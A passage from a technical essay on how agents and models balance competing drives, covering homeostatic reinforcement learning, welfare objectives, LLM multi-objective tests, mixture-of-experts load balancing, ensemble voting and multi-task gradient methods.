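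More recent work has put less emphasis on which drive wins. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues keep separate values for the parts of a reward so that designers can find out why an agent is failing to learn. These values could also show a designer which drive is losing. In *Giving AI agents a sense of control facilitates reinforcement learning*, Österdiekhoff, Heinrich and colleagues (2026) gave agents with several tasks an estimate of how much control they had. These agents switched tasks more often and at better moments, and performed better overall. They also gave priority to the more complex tasks, so a signal that improves the timing of switches can still favour some drives over others.

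## An agent with four bodily needs

An agent that adds up its modules' scores can leave a weak drive with nothing, depending on how each module values what it gets. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) used the same additive rule for an agent with four homeostatic needs, which become more pressing as the agent neglects them. Homeostasis is the process that keeps an animal's internal states, such as temperature and blood sugar, close to a target.

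The agent lives on a grid with four resources, each concentrated around a different corner, and sees only its own square and the eight around it. It reads four internal levels, one for each resource. Every level starts at 0.5, has a target of 5 and falls by 0.004 per step, so a level at its target would run out in 1,250 steps. Moving onto a square raises each level by the amount of that resource there, and the resources never run out. If the agent stays in one corner, one level rises past its target while the others fall. A surplus counts against the agent as much as a shortage of the same size.

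### The shape of a need

Each module looks after one level. Its drive is the square of the gap between that level and the target, and its reward for a step is the amount by which the drive shrinks:

reward = (gap before)² − (gap after)²

Reducing a gap from 5 to 4.9 yields 25 − 24.01 = 0.99, while reducing one from 1 to 0.9 yields only 0.19. The next mouthful therefore yields the most when it goes to the most neglected need, so the plain sum tends to favour that need without any special rule. The thirst module that lost at every step under W-learning did not have this advantage.

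The agent has no incentive to starve itself before a meal, even though closing a bigger gap earns a bigger reward. It loses 24 in reward when a gap grows from 1 to 5, and earns the same amount back when the gap returns to 1.

For comparison, Dulberg and colleagues built a single learner with one combined drive:

drive = √(gap₁⁴ + gap₂⁴ + gap₃⁴ + gap₄⁴)

The table compares the two reward formulas with a linear one, in which the drive equals the gap. One need has a gap of 5 and the other three have gaps of 1.

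| | Closing the large gap by 0.1 | Closing a small gap by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Modular agent | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Single learner | 0.99 | 0.007 |

The single learner's reward favours the neglected need even more strongly than the modules' rewards do. So the protection comes from the curve of the rewards and doesn't require splitting the agent into modules. With linear rewards, the modular agent would have no more reason to cross the grid for a resource it badly needed than for one it had almost enough of.

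### What the modules added

Both agents used neural networks to estimate Q-values, with about 1.09 million adjustable parameters in total. Every module received the same input as the single learner, including all four levels, so the modules did not have the smaller learning problem that the rabbit's modules had. Each agent learned during a single run of 30,000 steps, while its levels were falling. Dulberg and colleagues set the discount to 0.5 because that worked best for the single learner. At that discount, a reward five steps away counts for only about 3% of its value, which probably limits the harm from estimating each module's Q-values as if that module will choose the agent's later actions.

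The agents differed most clearly in how much exploration they needed. A reinforcement learner normally begins by acting at random to learn what its actions do. Dulberg and colleagues reduced the share of random actions from 100% to 1%, over periods ranging from 1 to 10,000 steps. The single learner did better with longer periods. The length of the period hardly affected the modular agent, which did at least as well as the best single learners even when the period was one step.

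They suggest that conflict between the modules makes the agent explore. When the food module is in control, it takes the agent to places the water module would not have led it to, and the water module learns from what happens there. This protects a weak module's chance to learn, provided that the modules take turns in control. If one module were always in control, the others could learn only from the places it led the agent to.

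The modular agent's levels also settled at their targets sooner than the single learner's, which overshot at first. Halfway through some runs, Dulberg and colleagues fixed the fourth level at 20, a value neither agent had encountered before. The modular agent kept the other three levels steady, but the single learner's control of them deteriorated and didn't clearly recover.

Dulberg and colleagues present this as evidence that modules cope better with unfamiliar conditions, but the reward formula could also explain it. A level fixed at 20 is 15 away from its target, which adds 15⁴ = 50,625 under the root. If the other two needs are at their targets, narrowing a gap from 1 to 0.9 then gives the single learner a reward of about 0.0008, compared with 0.19 without the fixed level. One need that the agent could not change would therefore make the rewards for meeting the other three very small.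 In the modular agent, the fourth module's reward drops to zero and the other rewards stay the same. A single learner rewarded with the plain sum of the four modules' rewards would be a fairer comparison, because the fixed level would not affect its rewards for the other needs.

A longer study by the same group, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), tested agents in more varied environments, including ones that changed over time, and with more needs. The modular agents adapted to the changes and still managed their needs well as the number of needs grew. In supporting analyses, the group traced both advantages to the agents' built-in exploration and to the more efficient way separate modules represent the task.

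Dulberg and colleagues suggest replacing the plain sum with an arbitrator that changes the modules' weights as conditions change. *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants* (Jang and Kim, 2025) describes such an arbitrator for five learners with the same goal. The arbitrator gives more weight to learners whose recent predictions were more accurate, within a fixed minimum and maximum. Across 26 Atari games whose goals and randomness changed during training, it won 50.5% of comparisons, and no alternative won more than 22.6%. Weighting by accuracy makes sense when every learner has the same goal, but among bodily needs it would reduce the influence of whichever need was hardest to predict, as the shifting weights in Critch's theorem do.

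### Where the curve stops protecting

In the ten-hour example, suppose that each drive has a target of ten hours and the agent minimises the weighted sum of the squared gaps:

0.7(10 − *h*)² + 0.3*h*²

This is smallest when 0.7(10 − *h*) = 0.3*h*, so *h* = 7 and B gets three hours, as it did under Nash bargaining. The weighted sum previously gave B nothing, but now gives it a share equal to its weight, because A's tenth hour is worth much less to A than B's first hour is to B.

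However, this result depends on the targets. If A's target is 100 hours instead of ten, A always falls at least 90 hours short, and its tenth hour is worth almost as much as its first. The sum would be smallest at *h* = 70, which is more hours than are available, so A takes the whole day. A drive with no upper limit can therefore crowd out the others even when every drive follows the same curve. The result also depends on the units. With the original targets, counting each of B's hours as 10 multiplies its squared gaps by 100 and leaves A with about 14 minutes.

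The curve also sets no minimum. The penalty for neglecting a need grows as the neglect continues, but the agent can still let a level fall very low if its other needs are pressing enough. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) describes simulated agents with a squared drive and a hard limit that ends a run as soon as any agent's energy leaves a fixed range. Dulberg and colleagues describe no such limit, so their results don't show whether the additive rule would have kept an animal alive.

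Economists usually assume that goals without an upper limit, such as a hobby or a moral aim, have diminishing returns, like the square-root utilities in the ten-hour example. Such a drive is never fully satisfied, but its claim to more resources weakens as it gets more.

### Three objectives that favour the worst-off need

Instead of curving each need's own rewards, a designer can leave them alone and change how the agent combines the totals. Let v₁ to v₄ be the total rewards that the four needs collect under some plan. Max-min picks the plan that does best for the worst-off need:

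maximise the smallest of v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄

Generalised Gini welfare sorts the totals from smallest to largest and gives the smallest the largest weight:

maximise w₁ × smallest + w₂ × second smallest + w₃ × third smallest + w₄ × largest, with w₁ > w₂ > w₃ > w₄

Nash welfare maximises the product v₁ × v₂ × v₃ × v₄, which is Nash bargaining with equal weights and a disagreement point of zero. The table compares these rules and a plain average on four invented plans. The Gini weights are 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15.

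| Plan | Totals for the four needs | Average | Nash welfare | Gini welfare | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12, 8, 8, 0 | **7.0** | 0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 9, 8, 7, 2 | 6.5 | **1,008** | 4.6 | 2 |
| 3 | 7, 6, 5, 4 | 5.5 | 840 | **4.7** | 4 |
| 4 | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | 4.5 | 410 | 4.5 | **4.5** |

Each rule picks a different plan. Max-min gives the fourth need the most, but moving from plan 3 to plan 4 raises that need's total by only 0.5 and lowers the combined total of the other three by 4.5. With Gini welfare, the designer can choose how strongly to favor the need with the smallest total. Nearly equal weights make the rule behave like the average, and putting all the weight on the smallest total turns it into max-min. The weights apply to positions in the sorted list, not to particular needs, so no need has a permanently small weight. With only two drives and ten hours, max-min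 and Gini welfare both give each drive five hours.

If the designer multiplies the fourth need's totals by ten, Nash welfare still picks plan 2, but max-min and Gini welfare switch to it because the fourth need now looks well off. That need's total then falls from 4.5 or 4 to 2 in its original units. A drive therefore gains from smaller reported totals under these two rules, whereas it gains from larger ones under the weighted sum.

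Max-min, which Humphrys took from Rawls, gives no credit for helping the other needs when the agent can't help the worst-off one. Gini welfare avoids this because the worst-off need then adds the same amount to every plan's score, and the other needs still count. Nash welfare avoids it only if the worst-off need's total is above zero.

All three are harder to learn than a sum. None can be split into a separate reward for each step, so the learner has to know how much each need has already received. The agent with four bodily needs gets this information from the current level of each need, which is low when the agent has neglected that need.

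A designer must also decide whether the formula applies to expected totals or to actual ones. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin and gives all ten hours to the winner. Each drive's expected total is five hours, so under max-min on expected totals the toss is as good as an even split. Under max-min on actual totals, the toss scores zero because the losing drive gets no hours.

### Language models with two needs to balance

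A curved reward protects a need only if the agent acts on that reward. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on simple text tasks in which a program reported the current levels and rewards after every step. Each model had ten runs of 100 steps per task. The rewards were shaped appropriately, falling if a bounded need went above its target and giving diminishing returns for goals without a limit.

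Both models could usually keep one level near its target despite random disturbances. With two independent levels, both often started well and then failed. In one run, GPT-4o mini had let the second level rise 287 above its target by step 28. From step 31 it added 15, then 20, then 25, and, with a few interruptions, kept increasing the amount until it added 325 at step 99, when the level was 10,984 too high. In the steps the paper prints from this run, the first level stayed within 10 of its target. The second need went unmet because the model added far too much to it, not because the model favored the first, since the two didn't compete.

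A model also sometimes neglected a level by no longer correcting it as random changes carried it away from its target, according to an updated account by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*.

Another task closely resembles the ten-hour example. At each step, the model divided a fixed amount (ten units in the runs shown) between two goals with diminishing returns. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began by giving three units to the first goal and seven to the second. From step 11 to the end, it gave all ten to the first. The final totals were 1,076 and 154. If each goal's value were the square root of its total, this would be only about 9% worse than an even division, so an agent has fairly little reason to give more to a neglected goal when returns diminish this slowly.

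Telling the models to balance the goals helped but was not always enough. According to the project's code repository, levitation-opensource's *BioBlue*, Claude 3.5 Haiku failed when the prompt mentioned only diminishing returns, but mostly succeeded when the prompt added that balancing was the most profitable strategy. In one run with this added hint, GPT-4o mini started with an even split, then gave everything to the second goal from step 6 to the end.

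Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that developers may train language models on linear sums of rewards, which would teach them to concentrate on one objective. They didn't test this, and it doesn't fit the timing well, because a model trained that way should favour one goal from the beginning. Their other main suggestion is that a model increasingly copies its own recent actions, which would explain the long runs of identical answers and perhaps the steady increases of 5. But a model that controls only one level also has past actions to copy, and it usually succeeds. A later abstract of *BioBlue* favours the copying explanation but doesn't explain why the failures appear only when there are several objectives.

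The paper shows selected failures but gives no overall failure rate. Pihlakas and colleagues point out that averages could also mislead, because some runs fixate on the first goal and others on the second, so together they look balanced. Their updated account still covers only the same two models, both from 2024. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so the results may not describe current systems. A repeat with newer models could also test whether copying causes the runaway behaviour. If it does, the behaviour should mostly disappear when the models are shown only the current levels and not the earlier actions.

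## Keeping experts in use in mixture-of-experts models

Many of the largest language models are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks called experts. Each token (a word or piece of a word) passes through only a few experts, chosen by a component called the router. Without some correction, the router tends to send nearly all tokens to the same few experts, and the rest learn almost nothing. Developers have been working on remedies for about a decade.

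### From token to output

A language model processes text in a series of layers. In a mixture-of-experts layer, the model represents each token as a list of numbers, x, and handles it in three steps:

1. The router gives every expert a score for this token by comparing x with a list of numbers it has learned for that expert.
2. The router selects the k experts with the highest scores. The others do nothing.
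3. Each selected expert processes x, and the layer adds up the results:

output = g₁ × E₁(x) + g₂ × E₂(x) + …

Here E₁(x) is the first selected expert's result and g₁ is its gate value, which comes from its score.

Skipping most of the experts saves a great deal of computation. DeepSeek-V3, built by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek (2024), has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for any one token. In each mixture-of-experts layer, the router selects 8 of 256 experts for each token. One further expert processes every token regardless of the router's selection.

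The formula resembles the learned weighting of modules in Gupta and colleagues' agent. But each of those modules had its own reward, while the experts and the router are all trained on how well the whole model predicts text.

### How a small lead grows

Training changes an expert only when the router selects it. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) called the resulting imbalance "self-reinforcing", because favoured experts learn faster and the router then selects them even more.

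Suppose two experts compete for each token, and the first expert's score is 0.01 higher on average, perhaps only because of its random starting values. Across tokens, the gap is spread evenly between −0.04 and 0.06, so the first expert wins 60% of them. Suppose each round of training raises an expert's average score by 0.05 times its share of the tokens.

| Round | First expert's average lead | First expert's tokens | Second expert's tokens |
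|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.02 | 70% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.04 | 90% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.08 | 100% | 0% |

After the third round, the second expert gets no tokens, so it can never catch up. Researchers call this routing collapse. Simpkins and Isbell's agent avoided the problem by training every module at every step. A mixture-of-experts model would no longer save computation if it ran every expert on every token.

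Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, give two reasons to prevent collapse. The first is that underused experts waste the model's parameters. The second, which is unrelated to what the experts have learned, is that developers spread the experts over many chips, and the chips with little to do have to wait for the busiest one.

The same feedback makes experts specialise. An expert that happens to receive more computer code gets better at code and is then sent more of it. A remedy therefore has to prevent a few experts from receiving all the input while still letting each expert receive more of what it handles best.

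### Penalties for uneven use

Shazeer and colleagues added random noise to the scores before selection, so that an expert just outside the top k sometimes gets a token. They also added a penalty to the training objective. An expert's importance is the sum of its gate values over a batch of tokens, and the penalty is

w × (standard deviation of the importances ÷ their mean)²

where w sets its strength. An expert can reach average importance by processing a few tokens with large gate values, so they used a second penalty to even out the number of tokens.

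Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, selected only one expert per token and replaced the two penalties with one:

α × N × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N)

N is the number of experts, f is the share of tokens an expert receives, P is the average probability the router gives it, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose four experts have shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, and the probabilities match. The sum of f × P is 0.52, and multiplying by four gives 2.08. Equal shares would give 1. Training can't adjust f directly because it is a count, but it can lower P. The penalty pushes down each expert's P in proportion to its f, so it pushes seven times as hard on the expert with the 70% share as on each of the others.

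Adding a penalty means the model is trained on a weighted sum of two aims, accurate prediction and even use of the experts. Fedus and colleagues tried values of α, the penalty's weight, from 0.1 to 0.00001 and settled on 0.01. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, found no value that served both aims well. Routing collapsed when α was small, and the model predicted text noticeably worse when it was large.

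Fedus and colleagues also limited how many tokens an expert could process. With 1,000 tokens, ten experts and 25% spare capacity, each expert can process up to 125 tokens. If the router sends 300 tokens to one expert, the extra 175 skip the layer. The limit caps the busy expert's load but doesn't help the idle experts, because the extra tokens aren't sent to them.

### Letting the experts choose

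*The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes another approach, expert-choice routing, which reverses the selection. Each expert takes a fixed number of tokens, those that score highest for it, so every expert has exactly the same load. Some tokens get more experts than others, which can be useful if those tokens are harder to process.

This guarantees each expert a share of the tokens that training can't take away. But it causes a problem for models that write text one token at a time. Whether an expert takes a token depends on how that token compares with later ones, so the selection carries information about text the model is supposed to predict. Wang and colleagues calculated that in a model with nine such layers, 16 experts per layer and an average of two experts per token, each layer could leak 2 × log₂ 7, or about 5.6 bits per token. That makes about 50 bits in total, while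 identifying the next token among the 32,000 in their vocabulary takes only about 15. A model could therefore do well in training by using the leaked information, then fail when it has to write text, because the later tokens don't exist yet.

### Changing the selection without changing the output

Wang and colleagues proposed a method that needs no balancing penalty, and DeepSeek used it for DeepSeek-V3. Each expert has a bias, a number that the router adds to the expert's score when it selects the top k. After each batch, the training program compares every expert's load with the average:

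new bias = old bias + u, if the expert had too few tokens

new bias = old bias − u, if it had too many

DeepSeek set u to 0.001 for most of training. The adjustment relies on past batches, so it reveals nothing about later tokens.

The table works through one token, with four experts and two places. The scores and biases are invented.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
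| Score | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Bias | −0.10 | −0.05 | +0.05 | +0.10 |
| Score plus bias | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Selected? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Gate value | 59% | – | 41% | – |

The biases make the router select experts 1 and 3 instead of experts 1 and 2. DeepSeek-V3 uses the biases only for this selection. It calculates the gate values, which determine how much each expert's output counts, by dividing each selected expert's original score by the total for the selected experts. Expert 3 therefore gets 0.55/1.35, or 41%. If the biases were included in this calculation, it would get 0.60/1.30, or 46%.

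The router can also select expert 4 if it stays underused. If the other biases didn't change, expert 4's bias would pass 0.30 after about 200 batches, and expert 4 would replace expert 3. Its gate value would be 0.30/1.10, or 27%. It would also learn less from this token than an expert with a higher score, because the gate value scales the training signal as well as the output.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, a model with one billion parameters had a perplexity of 9.50 with the bias method and 9.56 with a penalty. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) With the bias method, the busiest expert's load was 4% above the average, compared with 72% with the penalty. In DeepSeek's comparison on a model with 229 billion parameters, the bias method improved most of the results. It raised the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 70.7 to 74.5, but lowered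 the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 68.3 to 67.2.

### How much text to balance over

Qiu and colleagues found that much of the harm from forced balance came from how developers calculated the penalty. Large training runs split each batch among many processors. Each processor handles a micro-batch of a few texts, often from a single subject, and standard software calculated the penalty separately for each micro-batch. If all the texts were computer code, the penalty pushed the router to spread code evenly over every expert, so no expert could specialise in it.

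They instead combined the token counts from many processors before calculating the penalty.

| Total parameters | Texts balanced together | Perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 4 | 8.167 | 41.6 | 13.6 |
| 3.4 billion | 512 | 8.038 | 43.5 | 15.3 |
| 15 billion | 16 | 5.778 | 60.0 | 48.1 |
| 15 billion | 512 | 5.603 | 60.8 | 54.3 |
| 43 billion | 8 | 5.862 | 55.0 | 42.1 |
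| 43 billion | 128 | 5.779 | 57.3 | 46.3 |

Balancing over the whole batch helped because the text was more varied, rather than because counting more tokens made the estimated loads less noisy. Qiu and colleagues tested this by balancing over a random sample the size of a micro-batch, drawn from the whole batch. Perplexity in the smallest model was 8.041, almost as good as with the full batch. Weakening the micro-batch penalty to an eighth of its strength hardly helped.

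Experts also specialised more with the wider balance. Some handled a much larger share of one subject, and the router selected many of the same experts for related subjects, such as Chinese law and Chinese literature. With micro-batch balancing, the router selected nearly all experts about equally often for code, mathematics and literature. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured specialisation mainly by how often the router selected each expert, without a stricter test.

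Wide balancing also worked better when it was used from the start of training. In one series of runs, perplexity was 7.383 with narrow balancing throughout and 7.199 with wide balancing throughout. A run that switched from narrow to wide after only a tenth of training ended at 7.283, because routing patterns settle early.

The amount of text over which expert use is balanced seems to matter more than the balancing method. When Qiu and colleagues applied the bias method to micro-batches, perplexity rose to 8.521, worse than with the penalty. DeepSeek found that in two small models, a penalty calculated over a whole batch did exactly as well as the bias method, and a penalty calculated on each text did slightly worse. Wang and colleagues had calculated their penalty on each text but updated the biases batch by batch, so part of the bias method's original advantage probably came from balancing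 over more text.

Guaranteeing a drive three hours every day is like balancing each micro-batch, and guaranteeing it 1,095 hours a year is like balancing a large batch. The yearly guarantee suits a drive that matters only in occasional emergencies, but it doesn't suit thirst, which needs attention every day.

Wide balancing also has drawbacks. It slowed the training of the 43-billion-parameter model by 5.8%, mostly because some processors were briefly overloaded. Adding back a very weak micro-batch penalty cut the slowdown to 2.6% with little loss of quality. The bias method can still harm specialisation when a developer continues training on text from a single subject, because the whole batch is then alike. *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control* (2026) reports that setting the biases to zero after such training lowered perplexity but brought back most of the imbalance on that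 subject, so the biases had kept the load even without changing most of the router's learned tendencies.

### Routing in models released in 2026

Three large open models from 2026 keep the idea of adjusting the selection, but change how they do it.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which DeepSeek (2026) released as a preview, has 1.6 trillion parameters and selects 6 of 384 experts. It uses the bias method with the same step of 0.001, plus a very weak penalty for extreme imbalance within a single text. In the first three mixture-of-experts layers, a fixed formula chooses experts by token ID, so a given token always goes to the same experts and routing can't increasingly favor some experts over others.

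DeepSeek also had trouble with sudden jumps in the training error. These came with extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, and routing seemed to make the extremes worse. DeepSeek broke this "vicious cycle" by selecting experts with a slightly older version of the network. The method slows training by about 20%, so the training program turns it on only after a jump and turns it off again later. DeepSeek says it doesn't fully understand why the method works.

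The second model is Trinity Large, from the American company Arcee. According to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the routers were unstable in early training runs. One suspected cause was the fixed step size in the bias method, since a bias that always moves by the same amount can only jump back and forth around the right value. Arcee made the steps smaller as the loads approached balance and smoothed them over time.

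Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is the largest of the three. Its model card lists 2.8 trillion parameters and 896 experts, of which the router selects 16 for each token. An even load would give each expert about 1.8% of the tokens. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* calls Kimi's load-balancing method Quantile Balancing, which calculates the allocation from the distribution of the router's scores instead of adjusting biases.

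### Super experts

Experts with equal loads can still differ in importance. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for experts that produce extremely large values, then made the model skip them. They found three such "super experts" among the 6,144 experts in Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Original | Without 3 super experts | Without 3 random experts |
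|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 8.70 | 59.86 | 8.71 |
| MATH-500, a mathematics test | 88.0% | 1.4% | 89.0% |
| AIME 2024, a mathematics competition | 80.0% | 0% | 80.0% |

Without the three experts, the model answered nearly every MATH-500 problem by repeating itself until it reached the length limit. In DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, removing 10 of 15,677 experts cut the average score on five tests from 75.6% to 1.8%. DeepSeek had trained DeepSeek-V3 with the bias method, so balanced training evidently doesn't prevent a model from depending on a few experts.

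The router gives super experts exceptionally high scores for the first token of a text, and they turn that token into a representation with a few enormous values. Later layers then direct much of their attention to it. Researchers call such a token an attention sink, and models rely on it even when the token itself means little. When Su and colleagues removed the super experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B, attention to the first token fell by about 90%. The same experts had this role whatever the subject of the text, and further training of the finished base model did not change which experts they were.

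Removing a super expert ruins the model's output, but the expert doesn't dominate the model the way a strong drive dominates an agent. A person needs a heart to live, but the heart doesn't decide what the person does. The finding shows that a part's share of the work doesn't reliably indicate how much depends on it, so a designer who removed rarely used parts to save resources could destroy something essential.

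### Is an expert a drive?

Most experts specialise in things that nobody would call a drive. Shazeer and colleagues described specialisation by syntax and meaning, and Qiu and colleagues found experts that handled much of the mathematics or the Chinese text. Even these descriptions may be too tidy. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) presents evidence that the numbers a router learns for an expert come to summarise the inputs that expert has processed. The router then selects an expert because a token resembles the expert's earlier tokens, and the resemblance need not match any category a person would recognise. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) likewise argues that routing reflects geometry and not necessarily subject expertise.

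No expert has a reward of its own, so an expert that specializes in commas gains nothing when a text contains them and has no incentive to exaggerate or make threats. If it falls out of use, the model wastes some capacity, but another expert can learn the same work, while a thirst drive has no such substitute.

Balancing protects an expert's access to data and training, only one of the five kinds of protection a drive might need. It does not protect a goal. Suppose a developer trained a mixture-of-experts model on Ichihara and colleagues' two translation rewards. Every expert could process the same number of tokens while readability improved and accuracy declined, because the balancing rule uses token counts, not rewards. If a model has something like a goal, that goal may also be spread across many experts and across layers without experts.

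The bias method could still work as a rule for drives if a designer built each drive as a separate module. In the ten-hour example, the agent would assign one hour at a time to the drive with the higher score plus bias. A's score is 0.7 and B's is 0.3, and after each hour the winner's bias falls by 0.05 and the loser's rises by 0.05. A wins the first four hours, the fifth is a tie, and from then on the drives take turns. B gets three of the first ten hours but half in the long run, because the rule pushes the loads toward equality whatever the scores. To keep B at 30%, the designer would have to compare each drive's hours with its weight instead of with the average.

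## Ensembles, shared training and merged models

The experts in a mixture-of-experts model learn together inside one network. Developers also use three other methods, and a minority can lose out in all of them. They let several finished models vote on an answer, which combines the models' outputs. They train one network on several tasks at once, which combines gradients, the directions in which training adjusts a network. They merge separately trained models into one, which combines parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

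### When a majority is right

An ensemble is a group of models that answer the same question, and the simplest way to combine their answers is a majority vote. The main argument for voting is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one correct, and each voter has the same chance of being right, independently of the others. If that chance is above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows.

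For example, if three models are each right 70% of the time, all three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With eleven such models, the majority is right 92.2% of the time. If each model were right only 40% of the time, a majority of three would be right 35.2% of the time, which is worse than a single model.

The theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer. When hunger and thirst pull an animal in different directions, neither is mistaken, so outvoting one of them doesn't correct an error.

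Even on questions of fact, models often make the same mistakes because they learned from similar data. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The majority was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

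Adding more models doesn't eliminate the effect of correlated errors. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a limit on how accurate a majority vote can be when models share errors in this way. By its formula, if each model is right 70% of the time and the hidden scores behind their errors have a correlation of 0.5, a majority vote would be right only about 77% of the time even with an unlimited number of models, compared with about 78% for three independent models of the same individual accuracy.

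### Counting more than heads

A majority can also waste the knowledge of its best member. If one model is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, and their errors are independent, the majority is right only 79% of the time. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, proved that the best rule for independent models gives each one a voting weight of

ln((K − 1) × accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

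where K is the number of possible answers. With two answers, the 90% model gets a weight of 2.20 and each 60% model gets 0.41. The strong model can therefore outvote five of the weaker ones, but not six. When all the models are equally accurate, a plain majority is the best rule.

Developers may not know how accurate each model is on a new set of questions. Ai and colleagues estimated each model's accuracy from how often the models agreed, without using the correct answers. They tested four models from 2024, including GPT-4o.

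| | Majority vote | Estimated weights | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (which of two answers people prefer) | 72.2% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.3% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| ARMMAN (who will leave a maternal health programme) | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

The gains were small, and on MMLU the best model still did better alone. The weights helped more on MMLU questions where at least two models had chosen the same wrong answer, raising accuracy from 17.2% to 24.8%. So a program can recover some correct minority answers without an answer key, but this one missed most of them.

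Another approach is to examine the reasons behind the answers. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, arranged the models' reasoning in a tree, where models share a branch until their steps diverge. At each fork, another model compares the next few steps on each side and chooses the better-supported branch. Yang and colleagues had to train the auditing model not to favour a branch just because more models had taken it.

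A majority vote scores 0% by definition on problems where the majority is wrong and a minority is right. The auditor found the right answer to 65% of these problems on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, and 82% on a set of competition problems. An auditor will sometimes overturn a correct majority, but overall accuracy still rose by about 3 percentage points.

A voting rule can give a small minority a veto when one kind of error is especially common. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) describes 14 language models that check other models' work and approve it too readily. Its "minority veto" rejects an answer if a set number of checkers object, even when most approve. This keeps warnings from being outvoted, but it also lets a few mistaken checkers reject good work.

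All these methods protect a minority because it may be right. A drive that deserves protection for its own sake gets nothing from them.

### How one task swamps another

When several tasks share a network, each has its own gradient. Plain training adds or averages the gradients and moves the parameters in the resulting direction, so a task with a much larger gradient can determine nearly the whole step.

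In a network with only two parameters, task A might improve fastest in the direction (10, 0) and task B in the direction (−1, 1). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results shows how a small step in one task's direction affects the other task. Here the sum is 10 × (−1) + 0 × 1 = −10, so a small step along either gradient makes the other task worse. Researchers call this a gradient conflict.

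The average of the two gradients is (4.5, 0.5). Its effect on B is −4.5 + 0.5 = −4, so B gets worse even though the two tasks count equally.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed a method called PCGrad, which removes the conflicting part of each gradient before adding them:

new gradient of A = A − (A·B / B·B) × B

The dot stands for the multiply-and-add calculation above. Here A·B is −10 and B·B is 2, so A's new gradient is (10, 0) + 5 × (−1, 1) = (5, 5). Adjusting B's gradient the same way gives (0, 1). Their sum is (5, 6), which helps both tasks.

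In *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022) instead treat each task as a player in Nash bargaining. Their method, Nash-MTL, uses the step, up to a fixed length, that gives the highest product of the tasks' gains. With two tasks, this means scaling both gradients to the same length and adding them. A's gradient becomes (1, 0), B's becomes (−0.71, 0.71), and the sum is (0.29, 0.71).

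The table compares steps of equal length. Each figure is a task's improvement as a share of what it would be if the step followed that task's own gradient.

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99% | −62% |
| PCGrad | 64% | 9% |
| Nash-MTL | 38% | 38% |

If A's gradient were ten times as long, B's share would fall to 1% under PCGrad but stay at 38% under Nash-MTL, because the Nash bargaining solution doesn't depend on the units of each player's utility. Navon and colleagues regard this independence as the one Nash axiom that isn't natural for training, but they adopt it because a single large gradient could otherwise dominate.

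With more tasks, Nash-MTL multiplies each task's gradient by the inverse of that task's gain from the combined step, so a task that the others hold back gets a larger multiplier. *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) extends the method to tasks with unequal weights. Two tasks with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and gradients at right angles would get 84% and 55% of their best possible improvement.

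Neither PCGrad nor Nash-MTL can help when two gradients are exactly opposed. In the ten-hour example, every hour B gains is an hour A loses. PCGrad would cancel both gradients, and Nash-MTL would find no step that benefits both drives, so the division would stay where it started. Nash bargaining over the whole day gave B three hours because the disagreement point was zero hours for each drive. In Nash-MTL, the disagreement point is the network's current state, so the method protects what B already has, much as the veto committee does.

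### What Nash-MTL gained

Navon and colleagues tested the method on three tasks that use photographs of rooms: labelling the objects, estimating their distance and estimating which way each surface faces.

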